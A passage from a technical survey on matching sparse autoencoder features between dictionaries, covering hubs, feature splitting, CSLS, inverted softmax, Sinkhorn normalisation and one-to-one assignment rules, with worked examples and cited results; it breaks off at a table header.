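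Searching from the smaller dictionary avoids this forced sharing but leaves at least half of the larger dictionary unmatched. If the sharing is due only to the difference in size, k-occurrences should be moderately high across the smaller dictionary, close to the ratio of the two sizes. A few extreme values among many antihubs would point to hubs instead. Training a second dictionary of equal size would test whether the size difference is the cause.

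A small dictionary may also contain features that combine several concepts. Shi and colleagues call this hedging, where a dictionary with too few features can reduce its reconstruction error by merging concepts that tend to occur together. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives an example from an SAE with about 4,000 features, trained on Google's Gemini text-embedding model. One feature responds to the word "transform", the *Transformers* films, electrical transformers and mathematical transformations. The same study's SAE with 131,072 features has separate features for these. If several of them were matched to the merged feature, each match would be partly right, although the narrow features have little in common.

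Equal sizes do not prevent sharing. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality*, both Pythia dictionaries had 32,768 features and both Gemma dictionaries had 16,384:

| Layers compared | Pairs | Left after removing many-to-one pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m layer 3, Pythia-160m layer 1 | 26,578 | 5,853 (22%) |
| Pythia-70m layer 3, Pythia-160m layer 5 | 8,170 | 4,796 (59%) |
| Gemma-1-2B layer 12, Gemma-2-2B layer 14 | 4,214 | 3,553 (84%) |

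The counts alone are not enough to tell why features share partners. Some of the sharing may come from the small sample, because the Pythia comparison used only 30,000 tokens, and two features that fire just once, on the same token, have a correlation of 1. The same study compared two seeds on a one-layer model trained on children's stories, this time by decoder cosine. The average cosine was 0.9, and each feature matched a different partner.

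### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, one broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If all three narrow features match the broad one, the matches correctly show how the two dictionaries are related, and treating them as errors would lose this information.

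*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a split by two observable conditions. The broad feature fires on approximately the union of the narrow features' inputs, and the narrow features' inputs hardly overlap.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) work out an idealised version in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* The narrow features, or children, all have the same decoder vector as the broad parent, and each takes over a separate part of its inputs. The decoder cosine between each child and the parent is then 1. For activations, they use a similarity that is close to the Pearson correlation for features that rarely fire:

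$$\rho(h,g) = \frac{E[hg]}{\sqrt{E[h^2]\,E[g^2]}}$$

Here $h$ and $g$ are the activations of two features, and $E$ is the average over inputs. If child $i$ takes over a share $s_i$ of the parent's total squared activation, its similarity to the parent is $\sqrt{s_i}$. Children with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% would have similarities of 0.77, 0.55 and 0.32. With a threshold of 0.7, decoder cosine would match all three to the parent, while activation similarity would match only the largest. The squared similarities equal the shares, so we can check for a clean split by testing whether they add up to 1.

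Two children in this model have a decoder cosine of 1 with each other but never fire on the same input. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can also have perpendicular decoder vectors but identical firing patterns. Comparing only decoder vectors or only firing patterns can therefore lead to wrong conclusions about how two features are related.

Real splits can look quite different from this model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* follows a feature for words beginning with "a" through Gemini SAEs of increasing size:

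| Dictionary size | Share of "ab", "ap" and "as" words on which the "a" feature fires |
|---|---|
| 512 | 88–99% |
| 2,048 | 24–39% |
| 131,072 | 93–98% |

At 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of these words. The study breaks down each decoder vector into directions from the largest dictionary. The "ab" feature is 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction. If these directions are treated as perpendicular, the three narrow features have cosines of only about 0.33 to 0.41 with the broad feature of the smallest dictionary. A threshold of 0.7 would reject all three, so a real split would look like three features without a counterpart.

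The broad feature disappeared at intermediate sizes and returned in the largest dictionary, but only when the intermediate SAEs had fewer active features per text than the largest one. With equal numbers, it did not disappear. This fits Shi and colleagues' warning that a split may reflect structure in the model or may just help the SAE meet its training objective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchies. A split therefore shows a real difference between two dictionaries, but is weak evidence about how the model organises the concept.

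Not all features split. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a one-to-one match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features.

### Telling a hub from a split or a missing counterpart

Two tests separate these causes. The first is to check whether the shared partner fires on the same inputs as the features matched to it. The second is Leask and colleagues' insertion test, in which inserting a feature lowers the reconstruction error if the feature adds new information and raises it if the feature is redundant.

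Applied to a2 and its match b1, the tests give three different patterns:

| Cause of the match | Does b1 fire on a2's inputs? | Error after adding a2 to B |
|---|---|---|
| b1 is a broad feature that split | Yes | Rises |
| b1 is a hub and a2's counterpart is elsewhere in B | Mostly not | Rises |
| a2 has no counterpart in B | Mostly not | Falls |

The hub row is an inference from how the insertion test works, since Leask and colleagues did not apply the test to hubs. The patterns would also be less clear for a hub in a group of related features, because those features may fire on some of the same inputs.

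For splits, they linked all features whose cosine similarity passed the threshold, then replaced each group's features in the smaller dictionary with its features from the larger one. On average, the swaps reduced reconstruction error, which supports treating each group as a unit instead of forcing its features into pairs.

For example, a feature for the phrase "make sure" in the 1,536-feature SAE has no counterpart in the 768-feature SAE, where its nearest neighbours have cosine similarities of only about 0.3. On inputs where the feature fires, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE.

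Hubs that attract many features with high cosines but fire on different inputs were probably uncommon in the same pair of dictionaries. Among feature pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity, and many such hubs would have weakened that relationship. The result covers only two small dictionaries trained on the same layer of GPT-2. The insertion test is similarly limited, because it requires both dictionaries to describe the same activation space.

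## CSLS and other corrections for crowded neighbourhoods

Word translation posed the same matching problem years before researchers began to match SAE features. Two sets of word vectors are trained separately on two languages, and the task is to find each word's counterpart in the other set. Bilingual dictionaries provide the right answers, so researchers can count errors and test corrections for hubs. Feature matching has no such reference, so most of the evidence on these corrections comes from translation and image search.

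### Hubs in word translation

A word embedding gives each word a vector learned from text, so that words with similar uses have nearby vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues used 5,000 known translation pairs to fit a linear map from one language's vectors into another's space. To translate any other word, they mapped its vector and chose the target-language word with the nearest vector.

Some target words are hubs. Huang, Qiu and Church (2019), in *Hubless Nearest Neighbor Search for Bilingual Lexicon Induction*, searched from Portuguese to English with 500,000 words on each side and counted how often each English word was among the five nearest neighbours of a Portuguese word. The average count is at most five, but "conspersus", one of the rarest words in the vocabulary, appeared 1,776 times. Some common words were also hubs, with "these" appearing 1,042 times and "were" 798 times.

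In 2015, Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni proposed an early correction that ranks a candidate by the query's position in the candidate's own neighbour list. A hub lies close to thousands of queries, so most of them are far down its list. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) reproduces a comparison with Mikolov and colleagues' method, which lacks the correction. Accuracy from English to Italian was 38.5% with the correction and 33.8% without it, but from Italian to English it was about 25% for both.

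### How CSLS works

Conneau and colleagues then introduced cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which lowers the similarity of points that lie close to many others. For a feature $a$ in dictionary A and a feature $b$ in dictionary B,

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(a,b) = 2\cos(a,b) - r(a) - r(b)$$

Here $r(a)$ is the mean cosine between $a$ and the $k$ features of B most similar to it, and $r(b)$ is the mean cosine between $b$ and the $k$ features of A most similar to it. The score is the sum of $\cos(a,b)-r(a)$ and $\cos(a,b)-r(b)$, so it measures how far the pair's similarity exceeds each feature's average similarity to its $k$ nearest neighbours.

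Only $r(b)$ can change which partner $a$ gets, because $r(a)$ is the same for every candidate. The term $r(a)$ matters when the search runs from B to A, or when a researcher compares the scores of different pairs. For a fixed $a$, CSLS prefers a candidate $b$ to a hub $h$ if

$$\cos(a,h) - \cos(a,b) < \tfrac{1}{2}\left[r(h) - r(b)\right]$$

Because of the factor of one half, CSLS removes only half of a hub's advantage. If the hub's cosine with every feature in A is higher by some amount, $r(h)$ is higher by the same amount, and half of that is subtracted. This can still prevent many errors. In the earlier calculation with 8,192 features, the hub was the nearest neighbour of roughly 200 features that had no counterpart. Halving its advantage reduces that number to about 20.

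The only setting in CSLS is the number of neighbours, $k$. Conneau and colleagues found essentially the same accuracy with $k$ set to 5, 10 and 50, and used 10. With $k=1$, $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are both at least $\cos(a,b)$, so the score is zero for mutual nearest neighbours and negative for all other pairs.

To test CSLS, they looked up 1,500 words among 200,000 candidates, using 300-dimensional vectors and a map fitted on 5,000 word pairs. These are six of the twelve directions they tested:

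| Direction | Correct with plain cosine | Correct with CSLS |
|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 77.4% | 81.4% |
| English to German | 68.4% | 73.5% |
| English to Russian | 47.0% | 51.7% |
| English to Chinese | 40.6% | 42.7% |
| Chinese to English | 30.2% | 36.7% |
| English to Esperanto | 22.1% | 29.3% |

CSLS improved accuracy in all twelve translation directions, by an average of 5.2 percentage points. With a rougher map learned without any word pairs, the average gain was 6.7 points. Accuracy in matching whole English sentences to Italian ones rose from 42.6% to 66.1%.

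These gains are large for a correction that needs no training. But every test word had a known translation, so the test could not show how CSLS handles words without one.

### CSLS on the four-feature example

In the earlier example, all four features in A had b1 as their nearest neighbour, although a2 belonged with b2, a3 belonged with b3 and a4 had no counterpart. With $k=2$, the terms $r(a)$ for a1 to a4 are 0.55, 0.675, 0.575 and 0.30. The terms $r(b)$ for b1 to b4 are 0.75, 0.475, 0.375 and 0.15, so b1 gets by far the largest deduction. The CSLS scores are:

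| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | **0.30** | −0.43 | −0.53 | −0.50 |
| a2 | −0.03 | **0.15** | −0.65 | −0.63 |
| a3 | −0.13 | −0.75 | **0.15** | −0.53 |
| a4 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.38 | **−0.05** |

CSLS reassigns a2 to b2 and a3 to b3, which no threshold could do. In both cases, the cosine with b1 was only 0.05 higher than with the correct partner, less than half the difference between their $r(b)$ terms.

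CSLS also moves a4 from b1 to b4, which is just as wrong. The raw cosine of a4 and b4 is only 0.20, but b4 gets the smallest deduction because it is isolated. CSLS reorders the candidates, but one always comes first, so a threshold on the raw cosine is still necessary. With a threshold of 0.5, CSLS gives three matches, all correct, and rejects a4. With 0.7, the usual value for decoder vectors, only a1–b1 remains.

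A threshold of zero on the CSLS score would also reject a4 in this table, but it would not work in general. If a4 and b4 were perpendicular to all the other features, their CSLS score would be 0.20, higher than the 0.15 of the two pairs that CSLS corrected.

After the correction, each feature in B has a k-occurrence of 1, so no hubs or antihubs remain, yet one match in four is wrong. A fall in hubness means the matches are spread more evenly, which is weak evidence that they are correct.

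### Inverted softmax and Sinkhorn normalisation

Inverted softmax, which Smith and colleagues introduced for word translation in 2017, reverses the direction of the search. It estimates the probability that the candidate translates back to the query:

$$\mathrm{IS}(a,b) = \frac{\exp(\cos(a,b)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\cos(a',b)/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over all queries $a'$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the nearest queries dominate it. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, show that this gives the same ranking as

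$$\cos(a,b) - \tau \log \sum_{a'} \exp(\cos(a',b)/\tau)$$

The second term, like $r(b)$ in CSLS, is subtracted and depends only on the candidate. But if a hub's cosines are all higher by the same amount, this term grows by that amount too, so inverted softmax removes the hub's whole advantage.

Inverted softmax divides each candidate's scores by their sum over the queries, so every candidate's scores add up to the same total. This makes sense if each candidate has about the same number of matching queries. If ten narrow features in A all match one broad feature in B, the total is split among them, and each gets a lower score.

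Sinkhorn normalisation applies the same idea to both sides. It starts from a table of the values $\exp(\cos(a,b)/\tau)$ and rescales the rows and columns in turn until all rows have equal sums and all columns have equal sums. The final value for a pair is

$$\pi(a,b) = \alpha_a \exp(\cos(a,b)/\tau)\,\beta_b$$

where $\alpha_a$ and $\beta_b$ are the accumulated scaling factors. For a fixed query, only $\beta_b$ affects the ranking. Huang and colleagues prove that inverted softmax is the first round of this procedure.

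They call its premise the equal preference assumption, which means that each target should be the answer equally often across all queries. They also assume that every source word has at least one translation among the targets.

Their experiments show how much accuracy depends on the first assumption. They generated 10,000 clusters in 300 dimensions, each with one query and one target, so that equal preference held exactly. Plain nearest-neighbour search found the right target for 51.7% of the queries, inverted softmax for 73.8% and the full procedure for 78.9%.

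On real vocabularies of 500,000 words, the full procedure was the most accurate method in all 20 directions that did not involve German. In the ten that did, another correction was better. From English to German, for example, the full procedure reached 64.6%, compared with 66.5% for CSLS and 53.0% for plain search. In the researchers' bilingual dictionaries, translations were also spread most unevenly over the target words when one of the languages was German. So a moderate violation of equal preference was enough to make the full procedure, the strictest method, less accurate than another correction, though it was still much more accurate than plain search.

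### Centring, local scaling and mutual proximity

Centring, the remedy described earlier for a shared mean direction, gives the score $\cos(a,b) - m_A\cdot b$, where $m_A$ is the mean vector of dictionary A. The term $m_A\cdot b$ equals $r(b)$ when $k$ covers the whole dictionary, but CSLS in effect subtracts only half of $r(b)$. Centring assumes that one average describes all the queries, which is false when hubs come from clusters. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which scaling corrections did better than centring in searches between text and images or video.

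Local scaling and mutual proximity work with distances within a single set of points. Local scaling, which Zelnik-Manor and Perona introduced in 2005 for clustering, turns the distance $d(x,y)$ into a similarity:

$$\mathrm{LS}(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{d(x,y)^2}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_x$ is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A point in a crowded region has a small $\sigma$, so another point must be very close to count as similar. Schnitzer and colleagues used a more stable variant in their tests, $d(x,y)/\sqrt{\mu_x\mu_y}$, where $\mu_x$ is the mean distance from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours. CSLS adapts this idea to two sets by taking each point's neighbours from the other set and subtracting instead of dividing.

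Mutual proximity, which Schnitzer and colleagues introduced, uses all $n$ points instead of only the nearest ones:

$$\mathrm{MP}(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\{j: d(x,j)>d(x,y)\}\cap\{j: d(y,j)>d(x,y)\}\Big|$$

This is the share of points that are farther from $x$ than $y$ is and farther from $y$ than $x$ is. A hub is close to many points, so many of them are closer to it than an ordinary query is, and the pair gets a low score. The formula compares each point $j$ with both $x$ and $y$, which assumes that queries and candidates belong to one set. The researchers also give a simpler version that multiplies two shares. That version would carry over to two dictionaries as the share of B that is farther from $a$ than $b$ is, times the share of A that is farther from $b$ than $a$ is.

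Across 30 data sets with class labels, average skewness at $k=5$ fell from 2.5 to 0.94 with the local scaling variant and to 0.29 with mutual proximity. Nearest-neighbour classification improved mainly where the original skewness was above about 1.4, and no data set had a statistically significant loss. On a collection of Twitter posts about musicians, which had a skewness of 14.6, accuracy with one neighbour rose from 32% to 48% with local scaling and 49% with mutual proximity.

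A larger reduction in hubness did not always bring a larger gain in accuracy. In the dorothea data set, mutual proximity reduced the skewness from 12.9 to 1.7, while local scaling reduced it only to 11.7. Accuracy with five neighbours rose by almost the same amount with both methods, from 90% to 93%.

In the four-feature example, centring, the local scaling variant with $k=2$, and inverted softmax and Sinkhorn normalisation with $\tau=0.1$ all give the same matches as CSLS, including the wrong match between a4 and b4.

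### Gains in image, video and sound search

Recent tests of these corrections mostly come from cross-modal retrieval, in which a written caption is the query and the candidates are images, videos or sounds. A trained model places captions and candidates in one space. Pan and colleagues measured how often the right candidate came first:

| Candidates and model | No correction | Inverted softmax | Sinkhorn |
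|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K images, CLIP | 58.8% | 66.8% | 69.3% |
| MS-COCO images, CLIP | 30.5% | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| ActivityNet videos, DRL | 41.9% | 54.5% | 57.7% |
| AudioCaps sounds, CLAP | 40.1% | 41.5% | 43.6% |

On Flickr30K, the skewness of the k-occurrences fell from 2.24 to 0.50 with inverted softmax and to 0.07 with Sinkhorn normalisation. All these tests used the full set of test captions to estimate which candidates were hubs. Researchers matching features can do the same, since they have both dictionaries from the start.

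In *MINER*, Alquwayfili, AlMeshal and colleagues (2026) tested CSLS on MS-COCO. CSLS raised accuracy from 36.3% to 42.7% for a larger CLIP model and from 56.6% to 59.4% for SigLIP 2, a newer model from Google. As in translation, accuracy hardly changed when the number of neighbours, $k$, was between 5 and 20, but it was about a point lower at $k=1$.

CSLS can bring many neglected candidates back without removing the worst hub. Another test applied it to a harder set of cluttered images, as part of a method that includes close-up crops. CSLS cut the share of images that were in no caption's top ten from 1.6% to 0.4%. The largest hub still appeared in 182 top-ten lists, down from 212, when an even spread would put each image in about 25.

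### When a correction makes matches worse

Corrections can do harm when the hubs are estimated from different queries than the ones being matched. Pan and colleagues found that Sinkhorn normalisation raised accuracy in matching DiDeMo captions and videos from 40.8% to 48.0% when it used the test captions, but lowered it to 38.4% with validation captions and 39.6% with training captions. CSLS was less sensitive to the choice of captions in tests by Alquwayfili and colleagues, with a gain of 2.65 points using separate captions and 2.80 using the test captions.

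A similar mismatch could arise in feature matching. If a researcher selects a few hundred features of interest and matches only those, the deductions would reflect an unrepresentative part of the dictionary. Computing $r(b)$ from all of A avoids this.

The temperature can also cause losses. With 50 rounds and a $\tau$ of 0.005, Sinkhorn normalisation reduced accuracy on the cluttered images from 48.7% to 42.4%, while a single round with a $\tau$ of 0.02 raised it to 51.8%. Alquwayfili and colleagues report a larger loss from querybank normalisation, a relative of inverted softmax, which at its default setting reduced CLIP's accuracy on MS-COCO from 36.3% to 13.1%. They blame the exponential weighting, which at this setting gives nearly all the weight to a few queries. But Pan and colleagues got large gains from inverted softmax with an even sharper weighting, so the failure may depend on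 implementation details.

Inverted softmax sometimes lowers accuracy even in the task for which Smith and colleagues designed it. Conneau and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from English to Chinese from 40.6% to 35.7%, although it raised accuracy in the other eleven directions. The benefit of such corrections is also uncertain in work on program code such as *ADELT* (2023), a system that translates programs between deep learning frameworks. *ADELT* matches the names of functions and their parameters by their vectors. It compared CSLS with plain cosine and did not adopt CSLS.

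CSLS may also help less when some candidates have no counterpart. Alquwayfili and colleagues kept the captions for the cluttered MS-COCO images fixed and added images that belonged to none of them. As the collection grew from 3,248 to 11,232 images, the gain from CSLS for SigLIP 2 fell from 3.21 points to −0.03. They attribute this to weaker hubness in a more varied collection. Another possible cause is that CSLS favours the added images. They have no captions of their own among the queries, so their $r(b)$ is probably lower and CSLS deducts less from their scores. In feature matching, features of B without a counterpart in A would get the same advantage, as b4 does in the example.

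A correction can also improve long neighbour lists while making short ones worse. *Are we describing the same sound?* (Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) compared word embeddings with musicians' judgements of 150 terms for piano performances, and applied mutual proximity with a neighbourhood size of eight. Agreement with the musicians rose by about 20% for lists of around eight terms but fell for shorter lists, even though the skewness had decreased. Nearest-neighbour matching uses a list of one, but the musicians had sorted the terms into unranked groups of roughly five to ten, so their judgements are a poor guide to which single term is closest.

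### Is a crowded feature suspicious?

All these corrections penalise a candidate for being close to many queries. This is reasonable for "conspersus", which cannot be the translation of more than a thousand Portuguese words, but less so for SAE features, because a broad feature can correctly be the closest match for several narrow ones.

When b1 in the four-feature example stands for "colour" and a1, a2 and a3 stand for "red", "green" and "blue", CSLS would move "green" and "blue" from "colour", a sensible match, to less similar features.

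The assumption that every query has a counterpart is even less realistic. Nearly all common words have a translation, but the two SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained from different seeds shared only 42% of their features. Sinkhorn normalisation would still give each of the remaining 58% the same total weight as a shared feature. It would spread their matches over the leftover features of the other dictionary, producing matches that look orderly but have little meaning.

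Evidence from SAEs also counts against treating crowding as a warning sign. Lim and colleagues found that crowded features recur across seeds more often than isolated ones. They measured how crowded a feature is within its own dictionary, whereas CSLS measures how crowded it is among the other dictionary's features. But features in a crowded group that recurs in both dictionaries will have high values on both measures.

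No published work appears to have used CSLS on SAE features as of December 2026. Lim and colleagues matched features by raw cosine and allowed several features to share a partner. The closest work is *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026), which applies optimal transport, the mathematical framework behind Sinkhorn normalisation. It also uses a language model to describe each feature in a sentence and choose related features from these descriptions. Testing CSLS would take little extra computation, because $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ come from the cosines that nearest-neighbour matching already needs.

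In such a test, CSLS would be safer for choosing a partner than for deciding whether to accept it. Within a crowded group, the candidates have similar values of $r(b)$, so the deductions nearly cancel and the feature with the highest cosine usually stays first. Between pairs from different neighbourhoods, the deductions can differ widely. With $k=10$, a crowded pair with a cosine of 0.9 has a CSLS score of 0.45 if each feature's nine other neighbours have cosines of 0.65. An isolated pair with a cosine of 0.6 scores 0.72 if the other neighbours have cosines of 0.2. A CSLS threshold of 0.5 would therefore reject the first pair and accept the second.

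## Mutual nearest neighbours and one-to-one assignment

CSLS changes the similarity scores before matching. Researchers can also keep the scores and change the rule that turns them into pairs. The main alternatives to plain nearest-neighbour matching are mutual nearest neighbours, greedy one-to-one matching, optimal assignment and soft matching. All of them limit how many partners a hub can have, but they make different errors, as the four-feature example shows. Its cosines were:

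| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| a2 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| a3 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| a4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The correct pairs are a1–b1, a2–b2 and a3–b3, and a4 has no counterpart.

### Mutual nearest neighbours

Mutual filtering finds the nearest neighbour in B of every feature in A, then the nearest neighbour in A of every feature in B, and keeps only the pairs that appear in both searches. In the example it keeps only a1–b1 and discards the correct pairs a2–b2 and a3–b3, because a2 and a3 both have the hub b1 as their nearest neighbour. The filter also discards splits. If "red", "green" and "blue" all have "colour" as their nearest neighbour, it keeps at most one of those pairs, because "colour" has only one nearest neighbour.

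*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), by Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, uses mutual filtering as its main measure because it is the most conservative. But mutual filtering can still accept wrong pairs. If the similarities between two dictionaries of $n$ features were independent random numbers, each pair would have a 1 in $2n-1$ chance of being the highest in both its row and its column of the similarity matrix. About $n/2$ of the $n^2$ pairs would therefore be mutual nearest neighbours purely by chance, so mutual filtering also needs a similarity threshold.

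A looser version keeps a pair if each feature is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) used this with $k=5$ to find neurons that respond to the same visual concepts in different image models. Several neurons in one model can respond to the same concept, so the study also matched a model with itself and grouped these duplicates. It typically found about 50 concepts.

In the four-feature example, $k=2$ recovers a2–b2 and a3–b3, but three of the six pairs it accepts are wrong (a1–b2, a2–b1 and a4–b4). Applying the strict filter to the CSLS scores works better because it recovers the same two pairs and adds only one wrong pair, a4–b4.

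In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) applied the strict filter to neurons in language models with up to 30 billion parameters, using activation correlations over about 10 million tokens. The number of mutual pairs grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7, so larger models had more shared neurons, but these made up a smaller fraction of the total. Untrained networks produced few pairs and no such trend, which is evidence that the growth does not come from the matching rule alone. But this control does not measure how many real counterparts the filter discards. If larger models have more near-duplicate neurons that match the same partner, the filter would itself lower the fraction.

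### Greedy one-to-one matching

Greedy matching accepts the most similar pair in the table, removes both features, and repeats with the remaining features. *Semantic Convergence* uses this method to build one-to-one pairs from activation correlations. In the example, greedy matching accepts a1–b1 at 0.80, a2–b2 at 0.65, a3–b3 at 0.55 and a4–b4 at 0.20, for a total of 2.20. It recovers both pairs that mutual filtering lost, but it wrongly pairs a4 with b4.

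If there are no ties, greedy matching keeps every mutual nearest-neighbour pair, because any other pair containing either feature has a lower similarity and so comes later in the matching order. At any threshold, greedy matching therefore accepts at least as many pairs as mutual filtering. It accepts at most as many as plain nearest-neighbour matching, because any feature with an accepted partner also has a nearest neighbour above the threshold. In the example, at a threshold of 0.5, mutual filtering accepts one pair, while greedy matching and nearest-neighbour matching each accept three.

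Repeated mutual filtering gives the same result. Each round sets aside all mutual pairs and filters the rest again, until nothing remains. Dao, Hoang and Zhang (2023), in *A Benchmarking Study of Matching Algorithms for Knowledge Graph Entity Alignment*, propose this procedure for pairing entries that describe the same thing in two databases. In the four-feature example, the first round finds a1–b1 and the second finds the other three pairs.

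The result is a stable matching, in which no two features are both more similar to each other than to their assigned partners. *A Benchmarking Study of Embedding-based Entity Alignment for Knowledge Graphs* (2020) found that CSLS clearly improved nearest-neighbour matching but did not improve stable matching. A likely reason is that stable matching already prevents a hub from having many partners.

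### Optimal assignment

Optimal assignment chooses all pairs together. For two dictionaries of equal size, it finds the permutation $\pi$ that maximises the total similarity:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i s(i,\pi(i))$$

The Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the best permutation, even for thousands of features, where trying every permutation is impossible. It keeps a number $u_i$ for each feature in A and $v_j$ for each feature in B, with $u_i + v_j \ge s(i,j)$ for every pair. It can pair features $i$ and $j$ only if $u_i + v_j = s(i,j)$.

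The algorithm adds the features of A one at a time. If the possible partners of a new feature are already paired, it looks for a chain of swaps that frees one of them. If no such chain exists, it changes the $u$ and $v$ values just enough to make another pair possible, and continues the search.

These numbers also prove that the final result is optimal. Every one-to-one assignment uses each row and each column once, so its total cannot exceed the sum of all $u_i$ and $v_j$. In the example, the values 0.60, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.20 for a1 to a4, with 0.20 for b1 and zero for b2 to b4, satisfy every inequality. Their sum is 2.20, which equals the total of a1–b1, a2–b2, a3–b3 and a4–b4, so no other assignment can do better. The 0.20 for b1 works like the deduction for a hub in CSLS, but it comes from the competition for b1 rather than an average over its neighbours.

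CSLS cannot change the optimal assignment between dictionaries of equal size. A complete assignment includes each feature exactly once, so subtracting $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ lowers every total by the same amount. The correction can change the assignment when one dictionary is larger, because some of that dictionary's features are then left unmatched.

Greedy and optimal matching agree in the four-feature example, but they can differ even with two features on each side. In both cases below, a5 belongs with b5:

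| | a5–b5 | a5–b6 | a6–b5 | a6–b6 | Greedy result | Optimal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a6 belongs with b6 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.78 | a6–b5, a5–b6 | a5–b5, a6–b6 |
| a6 has no counterpart | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.10 | a5–b5, a6–b6 | a6–b5, a5–b6 |

When both features have counterparts, greedy matching accepts the wrong pair a6–b5 because its cosine is slightly higher, so a5 has to match b6. Optimal assignment avoids the error because the correct pairs have a total cosine of 1.58, compared with 1.02 for the greedy pairs.

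When a6 has no counterpart, optimal assignment makes the error. It replaces the correct pair a5–b5 with a5–b6 and a6–b5 because the swap raises the total from 0.70 to 0.85. Applying a threshold of 0.5 afterwards does not fix this, since it rejects a5–b6 but accepts the wrong pair a6–b5. Optimal assignment is therefore the better rule when nearly every feature has a counterpart, but features without one can cause it to break up correct pairs between other features.

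### Forced partners

One-to-one rules pair every feature in the smaller dictionary, even if it has no counterpart in the larger one. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different seeds and matched their neurons by activation correlation, once with nearest neighbours and once with optimal one-to-one assignment. Both methods gave most neurons the same partner, especially neurons with high correlations. Where the methods differed, the one-to-one partner often had a much lower correlation.

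Li and colleagues suggest as an explanation that one network might use six neurons to represent human faces and another only five. Optimal assignment could match five pairs well, but it would have to pair the sixth neuron with an almost unrelated neuron. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) avoids this problem by matching groups of neurons of any size instead of single neurons.

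One-to-one assignment can also pair SAE features that don't correspond. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to match SAEs trained from different seeds. The algorithm paired a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations with one for characters inside longer words, at a similarity of only 0.10. To exclude such pairs, they ran the algorithm separately on encoder and decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

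A researcher can also allow features to stay unmatched during the assignment. Subtracting the threshold $\theta$ from every similarity, and then accepting only pairs that add a positive amount to the total, gives

$$\max \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{accepted}} \left[s(i,j)-\theta\right]$$

with each feature in at most one pair. With $\theta=0.5$, this version gives only correct pairs in both two-feature cases. It also finds the three correct pairs in the four-feature example and leaves a4 unmatched. The Hungarian algorithm can solve this problem if the table includes extra dummy partners that stand for "no match". *Learning Partial Graph Matching via Optimal Partial Transport* (2024) uses the same device for matching with fractional weights.

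A one-to-one rule cannot match a feature to all the features it splits into, even with a threshold or dummy partners. If "colour" is paired with "red", the rule must leave "green" and "blue" unmatched or pair them with something else.

### Soft matching

Soft matching allows one feature to have several partners, each with a weight. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, base it on optimal transport, the problem of moving goods between two sets of warehouses at the lowest total cost. Each feature in A supplies $1/F_A$ units and each feature in B must receive $1/F_B$. The plan $P_{ij}$ gives the amount that goes from $i$ to $j$, and the best plan solves

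$$\max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,s(i,j), \qquad \sum_j P_{ij}=\frac{1}{F_A}, \qquad \sum_i P_{ij}=\frac{1}{F_B}$$

For dictionaries of equal size, there is always a best plan that pairs features one to one, so this version also forces every feature to have a partner and cannot represent a split. With unequal sizes, some features have to share a partner.

Equal weights can make this sharing wrong. Suppose A has features for "red", "green", "blue" and "square", while B has only "colour" and "square". Each feature in A supplies a quarter of the total weight, and each feature in B must receive half. The three colours supply three quarters, but "colour" can take only half, so a third of their weight has to go to "square". Giving "colour" a weight of three quarters and "square" a quarter would fix the plan, but a researcher would have to know about the split in advance to choose these weights.

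Other versions relax the requirement to move everything. *Shape-of-You* (2026), a paper on matching points between images, describes a penalty $\rho$ for departing from the required amounts. A very large $\rho$ restores the strict version, while a smaller one lets some weight stay unmatched. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) adapts soft matching in a similar way, because forcing every neuron to match makes a comparison sensitive to noise and outliers. The researcher using these methods has to decide how poor a match must be before it is better to leave a feature unmatched.

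Sinkhorn normalisation offers a faster approximation, but a higher temperature, here written $\varepsilon$, spreads the weights over more partners. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, tested two values on SAEs trained separately on image and caption vectors. They matched features by activation correlation, then measured how often the right item came first in a search:

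| Matching rule | Captions for an image | Images for a caption |
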